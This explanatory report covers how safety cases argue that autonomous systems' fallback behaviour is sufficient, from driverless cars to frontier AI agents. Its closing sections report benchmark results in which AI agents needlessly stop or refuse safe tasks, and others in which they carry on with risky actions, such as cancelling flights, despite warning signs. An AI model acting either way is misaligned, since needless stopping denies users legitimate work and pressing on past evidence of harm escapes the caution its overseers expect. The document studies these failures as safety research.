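# How safety arguments can show that an AI system's fallback behaviour is sufficient

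## What fallback behaviour and safety cases are

Fallback behaviour is what an autonomous system does when it can no longer carry out its task safely in the normal way. For example, a driverless car pulls over, a drone lands, and a ship's navigation software returns control to the crew. Anyone who wants to deploy such a system around other people has to argue, with evidence, that its fallback behaviour is good enough. That argument is usually part of a safety case, which sets out why the system as a whole is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

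Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a motorway using cameras, radar and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A stone cracks the lidar, and its distance readings stop. The car can still steer and brake, and the cameras still work. But the makers did nearly all their testing with the lidar running, so they have much less reason to trust the car without it. The software therefore slows the car, switches on the hazard lights and pulls onto the hard shoulder to stop.

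Engineers call an occasion when the car needs its fallback a demand, whether or not the software detects a problem. For example, a cracked lidar might keep returning readings that look like an empty road. The car then needs to pull over, but nothing triggers it to do so. This is a failure on demand, as is a fallback that starts but doesn't work. Engineers usually measure a fallback's reliability by the probability of such a failure.

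The car on the hard shoulder has reached a minimal risk condition, the state the fallback is meant to reach. Some risk remains, because other drivers do run into stationary vehicles on hard shoulders. The claim is only that stopping there is safer than driving on without the lidar.

A demand on the fallback can arise even when nothing has broken. Makers design a driverless car to drive itself in certain conditions, called its operating domain (car engineers mostly say operational design domain). These might be limited to motorways and to rain up to a set intensity. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe a car that can drive itself only on motorways and meets lane closures after an accident, which send the traffic down a minor road. The car is working properly, but it needs a fallback because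 the minor road is outside its operating domain.

Defining an operating domain is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York give the example of an office robot whose makers list "doors" among the things it will meet. Some sensors, such as lidar, cannot detect a door made of translucent material, so the makers also have to list what the doors are made of. But if they list too much, there are too many combinations to analyse. A domain can also have gaps. The York guide mentions software that looks for tumours in scans of patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, but not in between, because the training data covered only those ages.

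### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Pulling over works because a parked car is usually less dangerous than a moving one. Engineers call a system fail-safe if, after a failure, it can go to a safe state and stay there. An airliner far out over an ocean can't immediately reach a safe state, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, at least until the aircraft lands. Many real systems fall in between and are called fail-degraded, meaning they keep working with reduced performance.

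People use these words loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that writers on automated driving mostly used them without defining them, that published definitions were partly ambiguous, and that car safety standards largely lacked definitions. Their scheme sorts systems by four criteria and adds the term fail-unsafe for the case to be avoided. They also show that the scheme works for systems made up of other systems.

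The car with the cracked lidar is fail-safe as a whole, since it can stop. But its steering and brakes must keep working for the ten or twenty seconds it needs to cross two lanes of traffic, so the car is fail-safe only if those parts are fail-operational for that long. If one electrical fault disables both the lidar and the steering, the car has no fallback left. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause disables both the main system and its fallback.

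The same applies to ships, on a longer timescale. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can navigate by itself in a wide enough channel but has to give control to the crew where the channel narrows. The software has to hold a course until somebody on the bridge is ready, because a ship under way with nobody steering drifts towards the bank. According to *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*, the International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, with effect from 1 July.

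Other machines have fallbacks quite different from stopping. A satellite that loses power or its orientation while out of contact goes into a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and waits for commands. A submersible that sinks below its design depth should rise. Whether a fallback is any good depends on where the system is when it needs it. Landing is the obvious fallback for a drone over a field, but if a storm has blown the drone out to sea, it would have to land on water.

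### Why a safety case and not a list of tests

A safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the car, one claim might be that when the lidar fails on a motorway, the car reaches the hard shoulder without unreasonable risk. The evidence might be bench tests with damaged lidars, simulated motorway runs, trials on a closed track, and accident figures for hard shoulders. In the argument, the manufacturer explains why this evidence supports the claim, for example why the simulated traffic resembles real traffic, or why the damage in the bench tests matches the ways lidars fail in use. Much of this reasoning recurs across systems, so engineers also write reusable templates, called argument patterns. The York guide includes a set of them.

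Regulators could instead publish a fixed list of tests and approve whatever passes, which is sensible for many car parts. One advantage is that assessors who run the same test on the same part should get the same result, whereas they may well disagree about an argument they have all read.

Hawkins and colleagues hold that nobody can write out in detail every scenario an autonomous system may meet in an open environment such as a city street, because there are too many. Any list of tests is therefore a sample, and somebody has to defend the claim that it includes enough of the situations that matter. Engineers call this a coverage claim. A manufacturer that needs to make one is writing a safety case, whether or not it uses the term.

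Machine learning makes this worse. With ordinary software, an engineer can often infer from one test how the system will behave on similar inputs. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that a small change in a neural network's input may produce a chaotic change in its output, and that there is typically no theory to guarantee how it will behave between tested inputs.

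They also criticise checklists that belong to separate departments. In their example, a security team tests a robot's software for common vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has asked whether someone could make it move dangerously by feeding its sensors a doctored image. A safety case at least has a place for that question, because its main claim covers the whole machine, including anything that falls between the two departments.

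Kapusta and colleagues start from the position that no system is entirely free of risk, and that the people responsible must judge whether they can accept the residual risk, meaning what remains after all the safety measures. A safety case therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. It can also contain bad reasoning. A manufacturer with a weak fallback and a good writer can produce a case that reads well, and without a fixed list to check it against, an assessor has to know the field to spot the flaws.

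### The UN rules of 2026

Regulators of driverless vehicles have now largely accepted that trade-off. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

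There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country starts its own process to bring some or all of the second text into national law, and that a country that finds it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

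In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". His remarks are in the forum's session report, excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and dealing with hazards, and under the new rules auditors check it throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must also show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives UNECE's benchmark as driving at least as well as a competent human, and lists simulation, track tests and trials on real roads as the sources of evidence. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must keep measuring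 and reporting their performance, and each vehicle must carry a device that records safety-relevant data.

The monitoring is presumably included because a safety case is a prediction. If the engineers were wrong about how lidars fail, the first good evidence may come from cars on the road, and the management system should ensure that someone at the company acts on it.

Manufacturers still have to run tests, and assessors can run their own to confirm the results, but passing a set list of tests is no longer enough.

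Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that it would be within roughly a month, but the United Nations (2026) only notified the treaty's member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months from that date to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. China has meanwhile published a mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, dates to the same day. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If a car relies on a person to take over and the person does not, the standard requires the car to bring itself to a minimum risk condition and to be able to change lanes while doing so.

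The UN texts on fallbacks are still being revised. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", and probably a more accurate one for a car parked on a hard shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal on how a manufacturer should describe its system's response to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions.

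Three months after the vote, Britain submitted a paper on mitigated risk conditions to the group that maintains the rules. It lists the reasons a vehicle might need to reach one: a collision, a fault, a remote command to shut down, an exit from the operating domain, or a person who fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also raises open questions about how to define the condition and assess its risk. A second British paper identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision in the text. The guidance that should help with these issues is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date.

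In April 2026, the European Commission proposed a change to that draft, explaining that "sufficient", when applied to the fallback response, refers to the scope of the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many, and drops earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. There may be good reasons for this, since a robotaxi and a motorway lorry need different tests. But it leaves manufacturers to work out how much evidence is enough, and assessors to decide whether to accept that judgement.

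### Frontier AI agents and their fallbacks

A frontier AI agent is a leading general-purpose AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or place orders. Suppose a company sets one to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. Halfway through, the agent comes across thousands of records in a format that its instructions do not mention, and the only way to press on is to guess. It too needs a fallback, and there are six main ones:

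- It refuses, which means it declines the task or the next step before doing any of it.
- It stops where it is and leaves things as they stand.
- It asks a person what to do, and waits.
- It undoes its work, for instance by restoring the old database from a copy.
- It continues with fewer permissions, so that it can still read the records but not change them.
- It passes the work to a weaker model, which can probably do less damage and may also do the job less well.

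The agent itself can refuse or ask. The software around it normally handles removing its permissions or replacing it with another model, and can also halt it. So only some of these fallbacks have to depend on the judgement of the model that has run into difficulty.

The distinction between systems that can stop and systems that cannot also applies to AI agents, but less neatly, because the same fallback can be fail-safe at one stage of a task and not at another. An agent that refuses at the outset is about as close to a parked car as an agent gets. If it stops halfway through moving the records, it may leave half the customers in each database while the company's shop continues to take orders, and someone or something then has to keep working until the data are whole again.

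Researchers have begun to write safety cases for frontier AI as well, so the form of argument is available, but what it should contain is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already settled what "sufficiently safe" means for the system, and their guide doesn't cover how to settle it. The UN rules at least use a competent human driver as a benchmark. A company that gives an agent access to its customer database has no comparable benchmark, but like the car makers, it still has to work out what would show that a fallback is sufficient for that agent and that job, whether the fallback is refusing, stopping, asking, undoing, working with fewer permissions or handing over to a weaker model.

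## How the argument is put together

Hawkins and colleagues divide a safety case into two main claims: that the system is safe enough inside its operating domain, and that it stays safe enough outside it. Stage 7 of their eight-stage guide covers how to argue for the second claim. They first issued the guide in 2022, and the July 2026 revision mainly changed the stage on verification, so stage 7 is probably much the same.

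Each argument is a tree drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and evidence at the ends of the branches. In stage 7, three claims sit directly under the main one: the system detects when it is leaving its domain, it has a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable once it has left, and it is safe while it crosses the boundary.

One example is a driverless car that meets a flash flood. Flooded roads are outside the car's domain because its software cannot handle them safely, but the water rises too suddenly for the car to anticipate it.

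### The three claims and their evidence

To show that the car can detect when it is leaving its domain, its makers first have to write down how it will do so. It probably has no flood sensor, so they have to choose something it can measure instead and justify that choice given what its sensors can do. They also need a report assessing the dangerous ways detection could fail, such as detecting the water too late or mistaking a wet road for a flood, and a mitigation for each.

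The claim about strategy requires the most documentation. The makers describe how conditions outside the domain differ from those inside, then analyse what could go wrong outside. They might use Hazop, a method in which a team works through a design with prompts such as "late" or "more". For the flood, they might find that the car could float, or that it could stop where a lorry driver behind cannot see it. They then choose a strategy and justify it against a record of the risks that different stakeholders will accept. Finally, they need a verification report showing that the car follows the strategy.

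The wording of this claim is a little imprecise. In the diagram, the strategy "minimises" the risk, and the accompanying text adds that it does so to an acceptable level. But a risk can be as low as possible and still be unacceptable. If water is rising around a car, even its safest option may be too dangerous. The makers would then have to reduce how often the car gets into that position, for instance by keeping it off low-lying roads after heavy rain.

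The makers need a model of how the car switches between autonomous and non-autonomous operation, and evidence that the model is right. They must also show that they have found the unsafe transitions and reduced their risk. A car that hands control to its driver when the water has already reached its axles fails on this claim, even though it has detected the flood and has a strategy.

Hawkins and colleagues deal with failures inside the system, such as a cracked lidar, in stage 6, under a separate claim. A manufacturer whose car pulls over for both floods and broken sensors therefore has to use stage 6 as well as the stage that covers floods, even though the manoeuvre may be the same.

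There is little evidence on how much such templates help. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveyed two decades of work on them and found a lack of research on how they improve safety claims.

### Turning the claims into a rate of harm

The York claims contain no numbers, but adding some is fairly easy and makes it clearer which claim matters most for a given system. The table gives illustrative values for six quantities, not measurements of any real car.

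| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Demands per hour | 0.001 |
| d | Chance that the system recognises a demand in time | 0.99 |
| m | Chance of harm if it misses the demand | 0.1 |
| r | Chance of harm during the fallback | 0.001 |
| f | Needless fallbacks per hour | 0.001 |
| n | Chance of harm from each needless fallback | 0.0001 |

The rate of harm per hour is then:

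L[(1 − d)m + dr] + fn

Here r covers everything after the trigger: the crossing, a fallback that starts but doesn't work, and the time the car spends parked on the hard shoulder. Recognition that comes too late to help counts as a miss.

In a million hours of driving, the car meets 1,000 demands and misses 10 of them. One miss in ten ends in harm, which makes 1 harm. The car falls back the other 990 times, with a one in a thousand chance of harm each time, which adds 0.99. It also falls back 1,000 times for no reason, which adds 0.1. The total is about 2.1 harms per million hours.

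Suppose the makers spend a few years making the fallback ten times safer, so that r is 0.0001. The total falls only to about 1.2, because the missed demands, which the fallback doesn't affect, still cause 1 harm. Even a fallback that never hurt anyone would leave 1.1. Cutting the missed demands from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with the original fallback, also brings the total to about 1.2. Making both tenfold improvements brings it to 0.3.

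Better recognition helps only if m is larger than r, meaning that carrying on is more dangerous than falling back. This is very likely true for a car in a flood. It is less clear for the AI agent moving customer records, since stopping halfway may do more damage than guessing at the unfamiliar format. If so, an agent that recognises more demands and stops at each one does more harm, and its developers would need a different fallback before they worked on recognition.

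### What needless fallbacks cost

The last term, fn, matters because a car that pulls over for nothing can be dangerous as well as annoying. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) distinguishes between a "miss", a danger that the sensors overlook, and a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. A ghost can be dangerous if it makes the car brake hard at speed with another car behind it.

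ISO 21448, an international standard on car hazards that come from the design rather than from a fault, includes an example about automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the example requires needless braking to be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. They note that this limit is cautious because not every needless braking ends in a collision. In this report's terms, this amounts to setting n to 1.

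The harm from needless fallbacks depends on how severe each one is as well as how often they happen. *KnowSafe* (2023) reports tests of safety software for artificial pancreases, which dose insulin automatically. The tests used 11,095 simulated runs in which nothing was wrong. One system, a single machine-learning model, intervened in 96.9 per cent of them and had a new-hazard rate of 21.3 per cent. A rule-based system raised twice as many false alarms as another machine-learning system but created far fewer new hazards, because its interventions were milder. *KnowSafe*'s own system intervened in 5.4 per cent of the runs and created no new hazards.

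A more sensitive trigger usually misses fewer demands but causes more needless fallbacks, so designers have to balance the two. With the illustrative numbers, raising d from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents about 0.9 harms per million hours. Needless fallbacks could become almost ten times as common before they cancelled out that benefit. If each needless fallback were as dangerous as a real one, however, doubling their rate would more than cancel it.

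The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lifts with Auto GCAS, a system that takes over from a pilot to stop an aircraft hitting the ground. A lift door should almost never miss a person standing in the way, and reopening unnecessarily matters less because people can take the stairs. Auto GCAS has to keep its false alarm rate very low, because an unnecessary takeover can ruin a mission and pilots would stop trusting the system.

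Real detectors can also fall far below 99 per cent. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of them. They added three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position against the operating domain, the image against the training images, and the network's internal activity against its usual pattern. Together, the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors and rejected 39 per cent of the images that the network had got right. Adding the image check to the other two monitors caused nearly five more correct results to be rejected for every extra error caught.

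Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Their figures suggest that nobody should write 0.99 into a safety case without measuring it, although they are not estimates of d for a whole landing, because the study judged each image separately and a landing aircraft takes many. Results for driving are no more encouraging. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a monitor with one false alarm every two minutes still missed about half of the episodes in which the driving software's plans led to a collision.

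*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the same two errors for language models, as the chance that a monitor flags a safe output and the chance that it fails to flag an unsafe one. The second, the missed-detection risk, corresponds to 1 − d. The first, the false-alarm risk, gives f when multiplied by the number of safe outputs, which is usually large. If an agent completes 1,000 safe tasks for every one that needs a fallback, a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm risk stops it needlessly ten times for each real demand.

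### Why one average is not enough

The formula treats all demands alike, which can hide most of the risk. Suppose nine demands in ten come from heavy rain. The car misses 0.1 per cent of these, and a miss causes harm 5 per cent of the time. The rest come from floodwater. The car misses 9.1 per cent of these, and a miss causes harm 55 per cent of the time. The car still recognises 99 per cent of demands overall, and m still averages 0.1. But missed demands now cause about 5 harms per million hours instead of 1, because the car is more likely to miss the demands where a miss is more likely to cause harm.

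*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports a similar effect in a more detailed model where a car's perception could fail in every hazardous situation or in only one. The probability of an accident differed by a factor of three between comparable experiments.

The remedy is to calculate the harm for each kind of demand and add up the results. The worked example in ISO 21448 instead multiplies the rate of one hazardous behaviour by the chances that the situation makes it dangerous, that nobody averts the accident, and that the injury is severe. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object that several behaviours can lead to the same injury. In their example, ice falling from a lorry's roof may hit a driverless car because the car didn't see the ice and followed too closely, or because it swerved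 badly when the ice fell. They replace the single product with a sum over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event.

These probabilities depend on the car. A car that uses motorways more often spends more time behind lorries. A manufacturer therefore cannot simply look up L in traffic statistics, because the car's route planning affects how often it needs its fallback.

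### Starting from the harm instead

Hawkins and colleagues start by asking what happens at the edge of the operating domain. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, start instead with how much harm is acceptable. The top level of their argument is a quantitative risk norm, which lists kinds of loss (accidents and near-accidents) and an acceptable frequency for each.

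The rest of the argument is about keeping to that norm. The car needs reliable estimates of its surroundings and its own condition, including how uncertain those estimates are. Its makers estimate the probability of each kind of loss in a given situation, including losses from rare events such as an animal running into the road. They restrict how the car may drive until the probabilities meet the norm. They then have to show that the car obeys the restrictions and that their models are valid throughout its operating domain.

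The last of nine main goals is to stay inside that domain, and this goal covers the fallback. The car needs triggers that detect when it is leaving the domain, and it must then hand over to a person or reach a minimal risk condition. If the triggers fail and the car ends up outside the domain, it must detect this quickly and respond. Gyllenhammar and colleagues treat the residual risk after these measures as one that will always exist but should shrink as evidence accumulates. They do not break this goal into smaller claims, so York offers more help to a manufacturer who wants to know what evidence to collect about a fallback.

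The norm adds a limit to compare the car's harm rate with. Suppose the limit is one harm per million hours. The illustrative car exceeds it at 2.1, and would still exceed it at 1.1 with a perfect fallback. Its makers would know that they had to improve recognition, reduce the number of demands, or reduce the harm from missing them. With the York pattern alone, they could assemble excellent evidence about the fallback without finding this out, because Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others.

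The two fit together reasonably well, with the norm at the top and the York claims under the goal of staying in the domain. The combined argument is still some way from a finished safety case, because Gyllenhammar and colleagues leave out the evidence that would support their goals. The research gaps they list include how to reliably estimate what a car's sensors can do at a given moment. Without that estimate, d is hard to quantify.

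Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a third structure for the British defence laboratory Dstl. It makes claims about a sensor, about "guards" that detect trouble, and about recovery actions. It also makes a separate claim that these together achieve the required safety, which both of the other structures could use. A calculation like the one above would go under that claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also list objections that an assessor might raise, including that overzealous guards could make the wider system unsafe, and they recommend analysing the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

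### The list of demands

All these arguments depend on a list of what might go wrong, and none proves that the list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues say they do not expect the description of conditions outside the domain to be exhaustive, since engineers can analyse only what they can imagine. In their diagram, the evidence that the makers have identified the hazardous scenarios is the makers' own analysis.

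Gyllenhammar and colleagues make their list exhaustive by listing losses instead of causes and adding a category for "other" losses, so that every accident belongs somewhere. But the "other" category doesn't help anyone estimate how often such accidents will happen, or design a trigger to prevent them, so they also assume that the makers have properly considered all statistically relevant adverse events. They suggest using crash statistics to reduce the chance of missing a rare event, but concede that some rare events have yet to happen. Crash statistics also come mostly from human drivers, who presumably get into different kinds of trouble than software does.

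The sum that Putze and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It is an upper bound on the probability of harm only if it includes every route to that harm.

Omitting even a rare kind of demand can matter. Suppose the illustrative car meets an unlisted kind of demand once in 100,000 hours, a hundredth as often as all the listed demands together. The car has no trigger for this demand, so it misses every case. If one miss in ten does harm, as before, this adds 1 harm per million hours, as much as the car's misses of all the listed demands. A general check for unfamiliar conditions might catch some of these cases, but the makers cannot test how many without knowing what they are.

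An AI agent's developers have to list more things that could go wrong, because the agent can affect anything its tools can reach. If the agent is moving customer records, they would probably think of unfamiliar formats, a database that locks halfway through and contradictory instructions. They might well miss an old script that emails customers whenever their records change, which would send 40,000 messages on the night of the move.

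## Showing that the system knows when to fall back

Listing flash floods among the demands on a car's fallback helps only if the car can tell when it is near the edge of its operating domain or already past it. Otherwise, the car could still drive into a flood. Hawkins and colleagues assume that no system will do this perfectly, so the manufacturer has to defend a set of approximations.

### Measuring the edge

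A drone that may fly only in light winds can carry a gauge that measures the wind directly. But often no sensor measures the limiting condition itself, so the makers need a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the one they want. In the York guide's example, a car may drive itself only in rain up to a set intensity. It already has a rain sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers, so the makers treat the wipers' switch to their rapid setting as the edge of the domain. They can defend this because the wipers switch in lighter rain than the domain allows, so the car falls back too early rather than too late.

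That defence depends on the sensor being accurate. Dirt on it may keep the wipers slow in a downpour, and spray from a lorry may speed them up after the rain has stopped. The makers also care about rain mainly because it degrades the cameras and the lidar, so even a perfect rain gauge would measure the danger only indirectly.

The gap between the wiper threshold and the real limit is a safety margin. Hawkins and colleagues give another example, a drone that can handle winds of up to 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20, but treats 12 km/h as its limit. To see how large a margin has to be, suppose the real limit is R, the sensor can be wrong by e, conditions can worsen by g every second, and the system needs t seconds to get from the reading to safety. The trigger then has to be no higher than:

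R − e − gt

If the car's limit is 20 mm of rain an hour, its sensor can be wrong by 3 mm an hour, the rain can intensify by 0.1 mm an hour each second, and the car needs 40 seconds to pull over, then the trigger for pulling over can be at most 13 mm an hour (20 − 3 − 0.1 × 40). As the sensor ages, its error grows, so the trigger must be lower. Averaging several noisy readings reduces the error but delays the response. In a flash flood, the rain intensifies so fast that no margin is enough, and the car has to cope after the rain has already exceeded its limit.

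Some limits on a system's operating conditions can't be expressed as a single number. The York guide mentions a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and then encounters sleet. It also describes a car that can drive in fog only if visibility is at least 10 metres, it is daytime and the car is doing less than 60 mph, so the software has to check all three conditions together.

Readings can also hover around the trigger. A car that reacted to each one would repeatedly start to pull over and then resume driving. To prevent this, the system can treat itself as outside its operating limits for a minimum time. Alternatively, it can use two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. For example, the car might begin its fallback when rain reaches 13 mm an hour but resume normal driving only when it falls below 9.

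### A grid of recognition faults

Hawkins and colleagues ask makers to consider at least four cases at the boundary and three kinds of fault in each. The entries below give examples of these combinations for the car with the rain limit.

| Case | Timing: too early or too late | Accuracy: false alarm or miss | Holding a state: too long or too briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the edge from inside | Notices the thickening rain too late to reach a lay-by | Takes a lorry's spray for rain and pulls over | Drops its warning during a brief lull |
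| Crossing to the outside | Registers a downpour a minute after driving into it | Reads light rain through a dirty sensor | Cancels the manoeuvre halfway when one reading dips |
| Approaching the edge from outside | Prepares to resume while the rain is still heavy | Takes the shelter of a bridge for the end of the rain | Stays ready to resume after the rain has picked up again |
| Crossing back inside | Resumes before its cameras have cleared | Resumes in heavy rain on a false reading | Stays on the hard shoulder long after the rain has stopped |

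The makers have to show that they have dealt with every case that could be dangerous. Tests may be enough if a single number determines when the system should fall back. If many conditions interact, tests cover only some of the combinations, and the guide says that makers may also need simulation and analysis.

### How early to trigger

A wider margin means fewer missed demands and more needless fallbacks. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off in a simulated car and a simulated household robot. They record many runs and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others, and use these counts to calculate the probability that the system will stay safe from its current state. The monitor steps in when that probability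 falls below a threshold, as in their kitchen example, where the estimate is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9.

In one collision scenario, a threshold of 0.3 gave a third of a second's warning, 0.5 gave 1.8 seconds and 0.7 gave 24 seconds. Only the 0.7 threshold would leave time for more than a very brief fallback. Across all the driving scenarios, the longest warning was about 16 seconds at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and about 39 seconds at stricter thresholds. Wang and colleagues learned each driving model from only 30 recorded runs, which they say is well below what a formal guarantee would need.

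How much work a false alarm disrupts also depends on what the monitor does next. For the household robot controlled by a language model, adding a warning to the model's instructions cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and preserved 80 per cent of the completed tasks. The strictest setting, which halted the robot, cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but preserved fewer of them.

### An operating domain in words

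The agent that moves customer records has no equivalent of the wiper sensor. Its operating domain is probably a few sentences in its instructions, telling it to move the records, not lose any, and ask if something looks wrong. "Looks wrong" isn't a measurable quantity, so nobody can give it a numerical margin like 3 mm of rain an hour.

One way round this is to look at the step the agent is about to take instead of at its situation as a whole. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose software that pauses an agent when a requirement of its next operation is missing. They distinguish three gaps:

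- A specification gap is a missing input. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the payroll tool still needs an employee number, an amount and a reason.
- A verification gap is a fact that the agent cannot confirm, such as whether its last change went through.
- An authority gap is a commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved. A policy tied to particular tools decides what counts as high-impact, so the model doesn't have to guess.

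In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the software blocked between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions and let between 75 and 92 per cent of authorised tasks go ahead. Only 24 of the scenarios were safe controls, so the second range is based on very few cases.

These checks are proxies too, since the employee number may be present but belong to the wrong Sarah. Still, a developer can state exactly what the check measures and test it, as a car maker can with a wiper threshold.

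### Telling agents that they may quit

Telling the agent to stop when in doubt takes less work. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 scenarios. The scenarios come from ToolEmu, a test environment in which another language model simulates the tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each request is harmless in itself but leaves out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

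Each model ran with three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The "simple quit" version added that the agent could stop at any time. The "specified quit" version listed four situations in which it had to stop, for example if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible next actions. It also told the agent not to quit if a safe action was available or could provide the missing information. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the safety prompt, so nobody had tailored it to the test.

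Permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The specified instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness, on the same scale, by 0.03. The models differed widely, as these five show:

| Model | Safety, baseline to specified quit | Helpfulness, baseline to specified quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 to 2.22 | 1.05 to 1.03 | 72% |
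| GPT-4o | 0.89 to 1.87 | 1.16 to 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 to 1.14 | 1.06 to 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 to 2.11 | 1.96 to 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 to 0.41 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average and the six open-weight models about 0.15. The small average drop in helpfulness is a little misleading, because it combines a drop of about 0.10 among the proprietary models with a slight gain among the open-weight models, most of which rarely quit.

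There are other reasons for caution. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and scored the agents, and was also one of the models tested. An agent that takes no risky action gets the full safety score of 3, so an agent that quit every task immediately would get it too. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of about 1, which the scoring guide defines as a small chance of having done the job, so they had little helpfulness to lose by quitting.

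For a safety case, the biggest gap is that every scenario was risky by design. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of them, but the experiment cannot show whether it would quit 5 per cent of ordinary tasks or 50 per cent. The results therefore give some evidence about d, the harm formula's term for the chance of recognising a demand, but none about f, the rate of needless fallbacks.

### Tests that include safe tasks

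*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills much of this gap with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but a single changed detail in the other should make it refuse or ask. A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges its final reply. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero on the pairs.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1 per cent of those they should have stopped. They failed the remaining 19.4 per cent of the safe tasks, in some cases for reasons other than needless stopping, so needless stopping affected at most about a fifth of the safe tasks.

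Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini on the pairs, but with a different balance. It stopped correctly on 79 per cent of the tasks that called for it, compared with 65 per cent for Gemini, but did 77 per cent of the safe tasks, compared with Gemini's 91 per cent. A company would probably prefer Opus's balance for making payments and Gemini's for sorting photographs.

Stronger models have come out since, but more capable models aren't always better at stopping when they should. Newer Claude and Gemini models in the study stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse at stopping even though they were better at doing tasks. The models also weren't reliably more careful when an action would change something. Seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

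In many of these failures, the agent carried on despite having evidence of the problem. Among tasks where the problem emerged only partway through, 74 per cent of failures occurred after a tool had already returned the warning sign.

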